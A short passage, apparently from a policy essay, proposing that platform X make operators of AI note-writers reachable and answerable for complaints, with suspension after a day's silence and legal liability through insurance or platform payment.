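X could solve much of the first problem without giving its staff a veto over notes. It could require every operator to provide a monitored address, forward complaints that include evidence, and suspend the AI writer if the operator doesn't respond within a day. The operator would still decide whether to delete the note, but could no longer claim ignorance. Only legislators or courts can solve the second problem, for example by requiring operators to carry insurance or by making the platform pay when an operator can't.
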